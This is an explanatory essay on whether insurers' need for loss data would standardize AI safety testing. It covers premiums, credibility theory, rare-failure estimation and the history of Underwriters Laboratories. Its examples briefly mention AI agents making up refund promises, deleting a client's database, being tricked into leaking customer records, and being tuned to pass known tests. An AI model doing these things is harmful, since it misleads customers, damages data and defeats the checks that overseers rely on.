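# Whether insurers' demand for loss data would standardize AI safety evaluations

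## How liability insurance works and what AI evaluations measure

Liability insurance pays for harm that its buyer causes to other people. A company pays an insurer a fee each year, and if a customer or bystander sues the company, the insurer covers the legal costs and any damages up to an agreed amount. Businesses have long bought this cover for accidents on their premises, faulty products and bad professional advice. Many now also want it for mistakes made by artificial intelligence, such as a chatbot misquoting a price or a coding agent deleting a client's database.

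To sell such cover at a profit, insurers need some idea of how often AI systems cause losses and how large those losses are. In older lines of business, insurers sought this information by funding laboratories, writing inspection schedules and sending out questionnaires, and some of these became common tests for a whole industry. The usual example is Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment. AI companies already run many safety tests, but their methods differ and they report the results inconsistently. It is an open question whether insurers' demand for loss data would standardize these tests, and whether the resulting tests would be very useful.

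### One policy from application to claim

A hypothetical travel company puts an AI agent on its website that answers customers' questions and can issue refunds by itself. The managers have read that a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to honor a refund policy its chatbot had made up, and they would like someone else to carry that risk.

Companies seeking insurance go to a broker, who works for the buyer and compares offers from several insurers, although the insurer pays the broker's commission. The broker sends an application to an underwriter, who decides whether to insure the applicant, on what terms and at what price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that underwriters of AI agents ask whether customers deal with the system directly, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how closely people oversee it, and who in the company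 answers for AI risk. It also suggests asking for logs of past tests and incidents. Cristian Trout and three co-authors work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells both an AI standard and AI insurance, so they stand to gain if insurers take the advice. The other co-authors come from insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies, and do not necessarily endorse every claim.

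The underwriter offers a policy with a premium, or price, of $40,000 a year. The policy limit, the most the insurer will pay, is $2 million. The travel company pays the first $25,000 of any loss, which is its deductible. The policy also has exclusions, clauses that remove a kind of loss from cover. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers, for now, exclude losses that originate in the underlying AI model. Three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) hold over 80% of the market for business access to such models, so a single defect could bring claims from thousands of policyholders at once. This is a correlated loss, and insurers call their exposure to it accumulation risk. They protect themselves against very bad years partly by buying insurance from a reinsurer, which takes a share of the premiums and the losses. A reinsurer deals with many insurers and can ask all of them to impose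 the same conditions on their customers.

Some months later the agent promises refunds that the travel company does not owe. The company refuses to pay, customers sue, and the company files a claim. An adjuster, who investigates claims for the insurer, has to work out whether the exclusion applies, which depends on whether the model invented the promise or the company set up its agent badly. Trout and colleagues concede that in many cases nobody can determine this without proper technical logs. Suppose that here the logs exist and point to the company's set-up. The settlement and legal fees come to $325,000, of which the insurer pays $300,000.

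An insurer learns very little from one claim. If it has 200 similar policyholders, and 16 of them make claims in a year at an average cost to the insurer of $300,000, the frequency is 8 claims per 100 policies and the severity is $300,000. If it collected $8 million in premiums and paid out $4.8 million, its loss ratio is 60%. Insurers use the term "loss data" for records like these, along with lawsuits and incidents that never became claims. The causes matter as much as the totals, because an insurer can't tell from the totals which safeguards would have helped.

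### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Before the travel company bought the policy, it paid an employee to read a sample of the agent's conversations every week. Once insured, it might stop, because the insurer would pay most of the cost of a mistake. This is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the usual remedies: deductibles, premiums that follow each customer's own risk, monitoring, and conditions that the customer must meet to get cover or have a claim paid. Several of these are effectively safety requirements. An insurer that requires weekly review of conversations to protect its own money is also regulating the travel company.

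Adverse selection happens earlier, when companies decide whether to buy. If an insurer cannot tell good risks from bad ones and charges everyone the same, careless companies get a bargain and careful ones don't buy. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) report what looks like the start of this in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a study for the Geneva Association, a body of insurance chief executives. They surveyed 600 people with a say in insurance at firms that already used generative AI. Demand for cover was highest among the firms that used AI most often and those that had suffered severe failures.

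That evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. One of the two measures of demand was whether respondents believed their existing policies already covered AI, and the other was how much they said they would pay, an amount Jia and colleagues themselves call surprisingly high. An insurer can also ask about heavy use and past failures on the application form and charge accordingly. The problem is differences the insurer cannot see, such as how often each applicant's agent makes things up. A test that every applicant had to take would reveal some of those differences, which gives insurers a commercial reason to want one.

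### General, product, professional and cyber liability

Companies buy separate policies for different kinds of liability. The US Small Business Administration's guide *Get business insurance* describes the three oldest kinds. General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage, libel and slander. Product liability insurance covers companies that make or sell products against claims for injuries caused by defects. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance, covers malpractice, mistakes and negligence in services. Cyber insurance, which came later, covers data breaches, ransomware and network outages. It pays for lawsuits and for the buyer's own costs, such as repairing data. Most general liability policies do not cover cyber risks, according to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of US state insurance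 regulators.

AI failures can fall under product, professional, cyber or general liability insurance. Jia and colleagues give the example of an AI model that writes code with security holes, which could expose its developer to product liability, though the law on when software counts as a product remains unsettled. A firm that sells AI-generated legal services faces professional liability if the advice is wrong. If an attacker tricks an AI agent into handing over customer records, that looks like a cyber loss, and if a robot injures a visitor, that looks like general liability.

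Older policies often neither name AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover, and they may have to pay for losses they never priced. Affirmative cover explicitly includes AI losses. This mix of policies makes loss data harder to gather, because different departments can record similar failures under headings that don't mention AI.

### What AI evaluations measure

People in the field use "evaluation" for quite different exercises. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers can run on many models. Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for comparing models and spotting trends, but much less useful for pricing a specific deployment. The travel company's insurer would learn little about refunds from a model's score on a general test of factual knowledge.

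A performance evaluation is closer to what the insurer needs because it measures how often a particular system fails under the conditions expected in use. Testers might put the refund agent through 5,000 test conversations and count the false promises. If the conversations resemble those with real customers, the count can help estimate how often the agent will make false promises in use.

Red teaming is an attempt to make the system fail. The testers pose as fraudsters, try to talk the agent into refunding strangers, and see whether it will reveal other people's bookings. This can uncover weaknesses and the worst plausible outcome, which helps in estimating how severe a loss could be. The testers' success rate doesn't predict how often things will go wrong, because most customers aren't attacking the system. Trout and colleagues add chaos testing, a variant for systems of several cooperating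 agents in which testers corrupt one agent's output to see whether the failure spreads.

An organizational audit examines the company instead of the software. Auditors check who is responsible for AI risk, whether staff report near misses, and whether anyone can switch the agent back to an earlier version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers such outside assessments of safety and security practices at the leading AI companies. A company can do well in an audit and still run an unreliable agent, and the reverse is also possible.

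When two applicants submit benchmark scores, an underwriter often cannot tell whether the higher score reflects a safer model or an easier test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks of all kinds, including safety tests. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was no other score to check it against. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold about half the time. When both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders had disclosed 16.6% of the settings and the developers none.

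### Three meanings of "standardize"

Insurers could standardize the questions, the test procedure or the pass mark, and these are very different achievements.

The easiest way to standardize is to have every applicant answer the same questions. Trout and colleagues want industry bodies to write model application forms for AI, so that companies need not fill in a new one for each insurer. But the same answer may still describe different amounts of testing. A company that spent an afternoon red-teaming and one that spent two months could both tick yes to "Do you red-team your AI systems?"

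A common test procedure requires everyone to use the same tasks, present them to the system in the same way and score the answers by the same rule. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested the effect of changing the procedure by giving AI models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Software picked out the multiple-choice answers, while a language model graded the open-ended ones. The change moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, models scored 19.6 points higher in the open-ended format. Gringras attributes this gap to the measurement method, including the scoring, rather than to a change in the models' safety.

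The software around a model also affects its score. In a larger experiment with 60,112 scored answers, Gringras ran six models inside scaffolds, which are programs that direct a model's work on a task. One scaffold split each question into parts and gave them to separate copies of the model. On the same sycophancy questions, this lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. The models date from February 2026 and newer ones have replaced them, but using a newer model would not make the two procedures equivalent.

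A common pass mark is a minimum score or set of safeguards below which insurers refuse cover. Whether a model passes depends on the test procedure. Gringras reports that a model can score 90% on a bias benchmark and 99% on the same questions without the answer options, so it would fail a 95% pass mark only when the options are included. He also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score across his four benchmarks at 0.25, where 1 is perfect, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.88. He concludes that such a score should not decide whether a company releases a model. Insurers could instead charge lower premiums for better results, but they would still need comparable scores.

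### Developers, application builders and deployers

Who takes the test depends on who buys the insurance. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. Other companies use those models to build applications, such as Harvey for lawyers and Cursor for programmers. Deployers, such as a bank, a hospital group or the invented travel company, use AI systems in their own operations or services.

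Much of the legal risk falls on the business that serves the customer because, as Jia and colleagues note, model providers usually add liability waivers to their terms. An insurer can press the travel company to limit the size of refunds or have a person approve them, but the travel company has no power to retrain the model. And if the policy excludes losses that originate in the model, as Trout and colleagues suggest, the insurer has little money at stake in the model's defects. Insurers could therefore standardize the tests of refund agents without changing those of frontier developers.

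### From losses to fewer losses

The argument that insurance would standardize AI safety evaluations, and make AI safer by doing so, has six steps:

1. AI systems cause losses, and the people who suffer them claim compensation.
2. Insurers record the causes and costs, and share the data.
3. They use the data to charge riskier applicants more, or to require certain safeguards.
4. To tell applicants apart, they adopt a common test.
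5. Companies change how they build or run their AI systems in order to pass the test or pay less.
6. Losses fall.

Scholars disagree about how often insurance works this way. Trout, who generally favors the idea, says insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates. Supporters cite insurers that enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while critics cite others that underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged box-checking. *Operational Agency (2026)*, a work of legal scholarship, describes AI insurers as future private regulators who would audit systems and refuse to cover unsafe ones. It also acknowledges that the third step has been difficult for cyber insurers, who have struggled to identify which security controls reduce risk most, even as their questionnaires grew more detailed.

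Trout and colleagues doubt that AI insurers can start with loss data. By their account, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so claims records will always describe systems that companies have since replaced. They propose starting with tests and using the results in place of the missing loss data. AIUC has a commercial interest in this proposal because it sells a standard, AIUC-1, that companies can be tested against. The proposal depends on predictive validity, the degree to which a test score forecasts later losses, and insurers can establish that only by comparing scores with later claims.

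## How claims records and test results become a premium

Actuaries, the statisticians who set insurance prices, start from what claims should cost in an average year. Besides the frequency and severity of claims, they need the exposure, which is the amount of activity the insurer covers, such as one company for one year (a policy-year) or one conversation with a customer. With frequency counted per unit of exposure, multiplying the three gives the expected loss:

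expected loss = exposure × frequency × severity

The invented insurer with 200 policyholders had 8 claims per 100 policies, at $300,000 each. Its expected loss is 200 × 0.08 × $300,000, which is $4.8 million, or $24,000 per policy. It charges $40,000 per policy, and the other $16,000 must cover staff, brokers' commissions, reinsurance, unusually bad years and any profit.

### A pricing formula for AI agents

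Trout and colleagues build on this calculation in what they call a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × correlated-loss loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

"Probability" here is the frequency of losses per unit of exposure. Insurers usually measure exposure by a company's size or revenue, but Trout and colleagues would rather measure how much the company uses AI, for instance by counting its calls to a model provider. A company that occasionally summarizes documents with AI would then pay less than an equally large one whose AI agents answer all its customers.

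The next two factors are multipliers above or below 1. An agent with strong safeguards gets a discount, much as cyber insurers take up to 25% off for companies with excellent security. An agent in financial services costs more to insure than the same agent managing a shop's inventory, because its errors can lead regulators to intervene and can cause market losses.

Suppose the travel company gets a 10% discount because a person approves large refunds, a 10% surcharge for its sector and a 20% loading for correlated losses. The expected loss of $24,000 becomes $24,000 × 0.9 × 1.1 × 1.2, or $28,512. If the insurer wants 10% of the premium as profit, the $28,512 must make up the other 90%, so the premium is $31,680. These multipliers are invented, and real insurers would need a source for theirs.

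An insurer could count the same safeguard twice. If it estimated the failure rate by testing the agent with its safeguards switched on, the expected loss already reflects them, and a further discount for them would make the policy too cheap.

The formula also has no separate term for running costs, or for the capital an insurer must hold against a very bad year. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies deciding whether to adopt and insure AI, includes both in its premiums, along with a charge for losses under stress. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and tests its formula on simulated customers. It defines an insurer as solvent if the premiums collected in one period cover claims and administration. Better information about each customer did not keep the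 simulated insurer solvent. A heavy charge for the worst cases raised solvency from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

The correlated-loss loading is probably the hardest number to choose. Suppose that in 19 years out of 20, claims average $24,000 per policy, and in the remaining year a faulty model update hits every customer and they average $200,000. The long-run average is $32,800, so a loading of about 1.37 would cover it. In the bad year, though, the insurer owes $40 million and has collected perhaps $8 million. Signing up more customers does not help, because the same update hits them too. Xu and colleagues show algebraically that when losses share a cause, the variance of the average claim never falls to zero, however many policies the insurer sells. No multiplier would make such losses safe to keep, which is a strong reason to exclude them or pass them to a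 reinsurer.

### Credibility and the 1,082 claims

The $24,000 is based on 16 claims. If the true frequency were 5 per 100 policies instead of 8, the insurer would still see 16 or more claims in about one year in twenty. Actuaries allow for such luck by giving past claims a weight between 0 and 1, called credibility. The Actuarial Standards Board, which sets professional standards for American actuaries, defines credibility as the predictive value an actuary attaches to a body of data in a given use. Low credibility means there are too few records to rely on alone, even if they are accurate.

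The weighted estimate is

estimate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × prior rate

where Z is the credibility and the prior rate is whatever the actuary would have used without the new data. To set Z, actuaries first decide how many claims deserve full weight. The most common answer is 1,082, and Atkinson (2019), in *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions*, derives it from the requirement that the observed frequency should have a 90% chance of lying within 5% of the true one.

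1. Call the expected number of claims N. If claims occur independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation is therefore √N.
2. When N is large, the Poisson distribution is close to the normal distribution, in which 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean.
3. The requirement is met when 1.645 standard deviations equal 5% of the expected claims, so 1.645 × √N = 0.05 × N.
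4. Dividing both sides by 0.05 × √N gives √N = 32.9, and squaring gives N = 1,082.

An insurer needs the same number of claims whether claims are common or rare, but rare claims take longer to collect. At one claim per 100 policy-years, 1,082 claims require about 108,000 policy-years. The invented insurer has much more frequent claims, at 16 a year, and would still need 68 years to collect that many.

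AI systems do not stay the same for that long. Trout and colleagues estimate that developing an AI agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 8 months, compared with about 10 years for a car. To gather 108,000 policy-years in 8 months, insurers would need about 162,000 policies in force at once, all with that same claim frequency, and would have to share their records.

Even this standard is optimistic, because its derivation covers only how often claims occur. OpenActTexts' *Chapter 9 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, from an open actuarial textbook, extends it to total losses, where the size of each claim also varies. The number of claims needed is then multiplied by 1 + (standard deviation of claim size ÷ average claim size)². If the standard deviation is twice the average, which is plausible when most claims are small refunds and a few are major lawsuits, the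 factor is 5 and the standard becomes about 5,400 claims. Claims that arrive in bunches, as they would after a faulty model update, raise it further.

However, an insurer can sell a policy with fewer than 1,082 claims on record, because the 5% margin and 90% probability behind that figure are choices. An insurer that accepts a 25% margin, again with 90% probability, needs only 43 claims, or about 4,300 policy-years at one claim per 100. Insurers have also covered new technologies, including nuclear power, with far less data than the textbooks recommend. They can charge more to allow for the uncertainty and keep policy limits low.

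Actuaries can also give a small record partial weight. Under the usual rule, the weight is the square root of the number of claims observed divided by the number needed for full weight, so 270 claims get a weight of about 0.5. The invented insurer's 16 claims get 0.12. If its prior rate was 5 claims per 100 policies and it observed 8 over the year, its new estimate is 0.12 × 8 + 0.88 × 5, or about 5.4, which barely changes the price.

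Severity is easier to estimate than frequency. Trout and colleagues point out that a chatbot reproducing copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee doing it, so insurers can estimate costs from older kinds of claims. A lawsuit over a false refund promise won't cost much less if a newer model made the promise. But insurers can't learn from last year's claims how often this year's model makes such promises.

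### Test scores as "quasi-actuarial data"

With so few claims, actuaries give most of the weight to the prior rate. Atkinson suggests setting it to the estimate they would use with no claims experience at all. For AI agents, Trout and colleagues propose using performance evaluations, whose scores they call "quasi-actuarial data". An actuarial table lists how often different kinds of loss have happened, and a good evaluation similarly lists how often different kinds of failure happen in simulated use.

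The proposal is attractive because an insurer can get test results within days, while claims take years to accumulate. The results also describe the applicant's own system as it is now, including its instructions and safeguards, whereas an industry average would hide the difference between a careful company and a careless one using the same model. AIUC makes money if insurers accept this argument, but that does little to weaken the case for testing.

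The problem is that the price would then depend heavily on the test. Atkinson warns that the standard credibility method treats the prior rate as fully reliable, even when it isn't. In the example above, 88% of the estimate comes from the prior rate, so if that rate came from a test, almost all of the test's error would end up in the premium. Prior rates also normally come from a larger body of claims, and a test contains none.

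### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the travel company applies for insurance and reports that its agent made no false promises in 5,000 test conversations. The agent's true failure rate could still be above zero, and a simple calculation shows how high it could plausibly be.

If the agent fails with probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n when n is reasonably large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who were claiming zero complications after a run of successful operations.

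If an agent makes no false promises in 5,000 conversations, the upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence, is 3 in 5,000. An agent at that limit would make about 600 false promises in a million conversations. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 conversations without a failure.

To be safe, an insurer could charge as though the rate were 6 in 10,000, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire when the number is used in later decisions. Careful companies would then pay for failures their agents probably don't have, which encourages adverse selection. Drug regulators have a similar problem when they apply the rule of three to side effects that never appeared in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make some side effects look more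 common than they are.

The alternative is to combine the test with a defensible estimate made beforehand. If the insurer tries to assume nothing by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the test, its average estimate after 5,000 clean conversations is 2 in 10,000. If it uses the Jeffreys prior, another standard way of representing ignorance, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. The travel company's expected loss therefore doubles or halves depending on a technical choice. Knowledge of how similar agents have performed would be a much better starting point, and insurers could get it by pooling test results.

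The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent, but AI failures tend to cluster. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, took school math problems and varied the names and numbers in them about 100,000 ways. On a problem about juggling balls, one small OpenAI model had roughly 82% of its failures when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A tester who never tried 2/7 would have thought the model far more reliable than it was. If the 5,000 refund conversations are 50 scenarios reworded 100 times each, the company has learned little about situations outside those 50. If the rewording makes no difference at all, n is 50 and the upper limit is 6 in 100.

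How much a clean result shows also depends on whether the testers would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a report of no harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. For the refund agent, that could mean asking whether a person compared each promise with the company's policy or a program only searched for certain words. Companies may also tune their agents to pass known tests, in which case the calculation is a very poor guide to real use.

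Researchers have found ways to measure rare failures with fewer test runs. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes about 10 million ordinary samples. They first identify which inputs cause failures, then test those more heavily and correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. In the best case, this cut the number of runs by a factor of 156. They tried it only on small models and math problems with a few adjustable parts, and conversations with angry customers are harder to describe that way.

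Another method estimates the rate of a rare failure by first making the failure more common. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied models that had received extra training to make particular failures rare. They shifted each model's word probabilities back to where they stood before that training, and then further in the same direction, until the failures were common enough to count. They then used the count to calculate the failure rate in the trained model. With about 1,000 graded runs and an additional ungraded scan, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured values. The method requires the model from before and after the extra training, and the probabilities each version assigns to every possible next word. Developers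 have these, but the travel company, which rents its model from a provider, normally doesn't, and neither does its insurer.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses small tests to forecast the risk from the most dangerous requests in a much larger set. When tests of 900 requests were used to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That could help a developer decide whether a model is ready for release, but in an insurance price, a tenfold error could turn a $10,000 expected loss into $1,000 or $100,000. The forecasts also depend on the test requests resembling the real ones, which an insurer would have to check for each customer.

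### From failures to dollars

Suppose the insurer knows that an online retailer's support agent fails in 2 of every 10,000 conversations. The agent has a million conversations a year, so it fails 200 times. The insurer assumes that 1% of failures become claims, so it expects 2 claims a year. At $5,000 a claim, with no deductible, the expected loss is $10,000 a year.

The 1% is a guess. Most customers who get a wrong answer will ask again, give up or accept an apology and a voucher. How many go on to claim compensation depends on how much they lost, whether they noticed, and how the retailer treats complaints. Changing only this number changes the result a great deal:

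| Share of failures that become claims | Expected claims a year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | $1,000 |
| 1% | 2 | $10,000 |
| 5% | 10 | $50,000 |

The uncertainty from testing is small by comparison. If the retailer ran 100,000 independent and realistic test conversations and found 20 failures, the 95% range for the failure rate would be about 1.2 to 3.1 per 10,000. With the claim share held at 1%, the expected loss would be between about $6,000 and $15,000. Ten times as many tests would narrow that range but not the gap between $1,000 and $50,000, because only loss data show which failures cost money.

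How much the insurer pays also depends on the policy's terms. The travel company's policy has a $25,000 deductible, so the insurer would pay nothing on separate $5,000 claims. If 60 customers sued together and the policy treated their claims as a single $300,000 loss, the insurer would pay $275,000. The insurer can't determine which of these will happen by testing the agent.

Xu and colleagues try to close the gap by estimating the cost of each action an agent takes. Their method uses the agent's activity log, the value of the data or money the agent could affect, and the terms of the policy. The same change to a database might be harmless in a test environment but ruinous at a bank. On simulated customers, a price based only on which AI product the customer used was off by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for their method. Low-risk customers overpaid under the product-based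 price and began to leave.

That comparison is less impressive than it sounds because the "true" costs came from Xu and colleagues' own rules. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 resulting labels, but Xu and colleagues say this does not confirm the dollar amounts. They based those on public incidents because settled claims records for AI agents do not yet exist. They offer the results as evidence about which pricing methods work better, and hope insurers will eventually replace the assumed costs with real ones.

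Insurers may not need 108,000 policy-years to start doing so. Suppose one insured 50 retailers like the one above. They would have about 10,000 failures a year, and if 1% led to claims, the insurer would receive 100. It could count the claims in its own files and estimate the failures by having people review a large random sample of real conversations. That would give the share of failures that become claims to within about a fifth either way, plus any error in the failure estimate. The share probably depends more on customers, contracts and courts than on the model, so it might remain useful after the retailers switched models, unless the new model failed in costlier ways. The insurer could then test the new model to estimate its failure rate and use past claims to price those failures.

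To price AI from test results across many companies, insurers would need those companies to agree on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures in use by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate found in testing, under three definitions of failure. The strictest counts only harmful answers, a broader one adds cases where the model should have refused and didn't, and the broadest also includes gibberish. An insurer that combined one retailer's harmful answers with another's gibberish would get a meaningless failure rate. Claims files that record "AI error" without describing what the agent did would cause the same problem. Insurers therefore have a reason to standardize the definitions of failure, in both tests and claims files, before they argue about the pass mark.

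## Insurer-funded product testing: Underwriters Laboratories, fire ratings and crash tests

Fire insurers in the 1890s knew roughly as little about electricity as insurers now know about AI agents. Electric wiring was spreading through American cities and sometimes set buildings on fire, but nobody had enough records to say how often. Insurers could not wait for the records, because a single city fire could ruin them. *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* (Crawford and Goh, 2025) reports that the San Francisco earthquake and fires of 1906 erased all the underwriting profit the industry had made since 1860.

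### The founding of Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers' interest in testing grew out of the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. Its builders ran miles of electrical wire close to cheap jute and plaster, and insurers considered refusing to cover the fair. William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected wiring for Boston's fire insurers, is the hero of *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorized history of Underwriters Laboratories. He had already urged his employers to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but they had turned him down. In Chicago he inspected the fair's wiring and exhibits, and the insurers agreed to cover the fair partly because of his work.

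Two insurance groups, the Chicago Underwriters' Association and the Western Insurance Union, then funded a laboratory for Merrill, according to UL Standards & Engagement, the body that now writes UL's standards. It opened in 1894 above a fire patrol station, in a room that doubled as a hayloft. Merrill's first report covered an asbestos paper that its maker sold as fireproof, nonabsorbent insulation. He found that the paper was fireproof, but that it was absorbent and did not insulate. In 1895 he and his small team ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

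The asbestos test also shows that a good test can be narrow. UL and the fire insurers helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools, but asbestos later proved deadly to people who inhaled it. The laboratory tested for fire risk because its insurers covered fire losses.

UL introduced its label in 1906. Manufacturers sent in samples and paid a fee whether or not the product passed. About half of the products passed. UL inspectors then visited the factory to check that the goods on the production line matched the samples. Between 1915 and 1923, label output rose from 50 million a year to 50 million a month.

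By then insurers were no longer paying for most of this. In 1917 UL separated financially from the National Board of Fire Underwriters (NBFU), the insurers' national association and UL's main backer, and came to rely on fees from the manufacturers whose products it judged. Insurers had therefore funded UL, the best-known example of insurer-funded testing, for about 23 years. Prominent underwriters still sat on the councils that reviewed its findings.

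### How a voluntary label became hard to avoid

The insurers wrote rules for wiring as well as testing the parts. The NBFU called together electrical inspectors in 1892 and published an electrical code in 1897. This became the National Electrical Code, which states and cities adopt into law. The code does not approve particular brands, so inspectors treat the UL label as evidence that a switch or a circuit breaker is suitable. Aronstein (2007) explains in *Hazardous FPE Circuit Breakers and Panels* that inspectors would not accept an installation whose equipment lacked the label.

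Retailers added to the pressure. *Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit, 1990), an independent study of public and private regulation, notes that J. C. Penney and other big chains wrote private safety standards into their purchase orders. Some insurers also charged manufacturers more for product liability cover if they used a laboratory other than UL. People in the trade often said that nobody could sell an electric appliance in America without a UL listing.

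Certification was less common for woodstoves, which were subject to weaker codes. In the mid-1970s, only scattered local rules required an independent laboratory to certify a stove, and no more than 10 to 25% of stoves were certified, while every microwave oven and television set on the market had a UL listing. Insurers cared about fires from either source, so the difference probably came from the codes and the retailers. This matters for AI because a company can usually put a refund agent on its website without an inspector's approval.

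### Bench tests and loss statistics

The evidence mostly suggests that UL's engineers did not work out their pass marks from insurers' claims, which makes UL a weaker precedent for the idea that demand for loss data produces safety tests. Fire losses gave insurers a reason to pay for a laboratory, but its engineers, one of whom summed up the method as "we give it hell," set products on fire, soaked them, dropped them and recorded what happened.

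UL did collect some evidence from real use. Its 1911 report template had a section for a device's record in service, and its newsletter, launched in 1915, described fires and fatal accidents with electrical causes. Such accounts can help testers decide what to test, but they can't be used to estimate how many fires a thousand lamps will cause, because they leave out the lamps that never caused trouble.

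The tests themselves became very consistent. In 1920 UL's time-temperature curve, which sets how hot a test fire must be at each moment, became a US standard. Builders could then compare walls, floors and columns by how long they withstood the same fire. UL's engineers found that ordinary wood lath and plaster lasted about five minutes in a fully developed fire and that its most common substitute lasted less than two, so nobody needed claims records to see which was worse.

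Cheit looks closely at how UL chose the numbers in its 1979 woodstove standard. UL attributed its standards to engineering principles, research, test records and field experience. Cheit found that many of the requirements came from older UL standards for other products, and that the reasoning behind the originals was often educated guesswork. To test glass doors, UL swung a two-inch steel ball at them from a height of 16.25 inches, imitating an accidental jab with a poker. An engineer told Cheit that the swing "seemed about right." The limit on how much a stove could heat a nearby wall, 117°F above room temperature, was also largely a guess.

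UL's woodstove standard included no test for creosote, a tarry residue that builds up in chimneys and ignites. Cheit attributes about 60% of woodstove fires to creosote, although elsewhere in the book he ranks it second among the causes. UL ran its fire tests with very dry wood at high temperatures, the conditions that produce the least creosote. Its staff considered creosote the user's problem, and an engineer said UL would test for it if the industry asked and paid. Another laboratory already offered such tests. If insurance claims had determined what UL tested, creosote would presumably have been a high priority.

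A common test also has to assume how people will use the product. *Consumer Reports* marked down one stove for throwing sparks into the room, but UL passed it because UL assumed that the owner would put a protective mat on the floor. An airline's engineer found that a flexible hose could make fire extinguishers almost ten times as effective in an aircraft cabin, but UL's general standard for small extinguishers didn't require one, and the aviation market was too small for UL to change the standard.

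The tests may still have been useful, since UL often built in large safety margins and a wire that overheats on a bench will probably overheat in a wall. It is harder to say how much good they did. Crawford and Goh report that the number of American homes affected by fire fell from over 750,000 in 1980 to just over 350,000 in 2023, and they credit much of the fall to codes and standards that began with UL and the NBFU. But by 1980 UL had been labeling products for more than 70 years, and smoke alarms and a decline in smoking probably explain a good part of the fall since then. Cheit found that fire reports were too vague to show whether certified woodstoves were safer than uncertified ones.

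UL's history therefore supports the proposal by Trout and colleagues to start with tests rather than wait for insurance claims. It only weakly supports the stronger idea that insurers' need for loss data would standardize the tests, since UL standardized many tests with little such data.

### How inspections become prices

Insurers inspected whole cities as well as lamps and switches. After the Baltimore fire of 1904, which cost insurers $30 million, the NBFU appointed a committee to study fire risk in crowded cities. By 1906 the committee had reported on 55 cities, with recommendations on building codes and fire defenses. Within 18 months of its first report, 43 of the cities had spent a total of $5 million on improvements.

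The modern equivalent is the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule of the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a company that supplies data and rating tools to American insurers. It converts an inspection into a price in several steps:

1. ISO scores a community out of a possible 105.5 points. The fire department accounts for up to 50, the water supply for 40 and emergency communications for 10, with 5.5 extra points for prevention work such as fire safety education.
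2. It deducts points if the fire department and the water supply are badly matched, since good crews can do little without water.
3. It converts the total into a class from 1, the best, to 10. A town with 79 points is in class 3.
4. Insurers that use the classes attach a price to each one.

In a hypothetical example, an insurer might charge $1,000 to cover a house in a class 3 town and $1,150 for the same house in a class 7 town. That difference could lead a town council to buy a new fire engine. A homeowner acting alone can't do much about the town's class, just as the travel company can't retrain the model behind its refund agent.

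ISO uses a second schedule to grade how well a community enforces its building code, including how it trains inspectors and checks building plans. A strict code that nobody enforces earns a poor grade. Similarly, an insurer has to find out whether anyone at an AI company follows its written safety policy.

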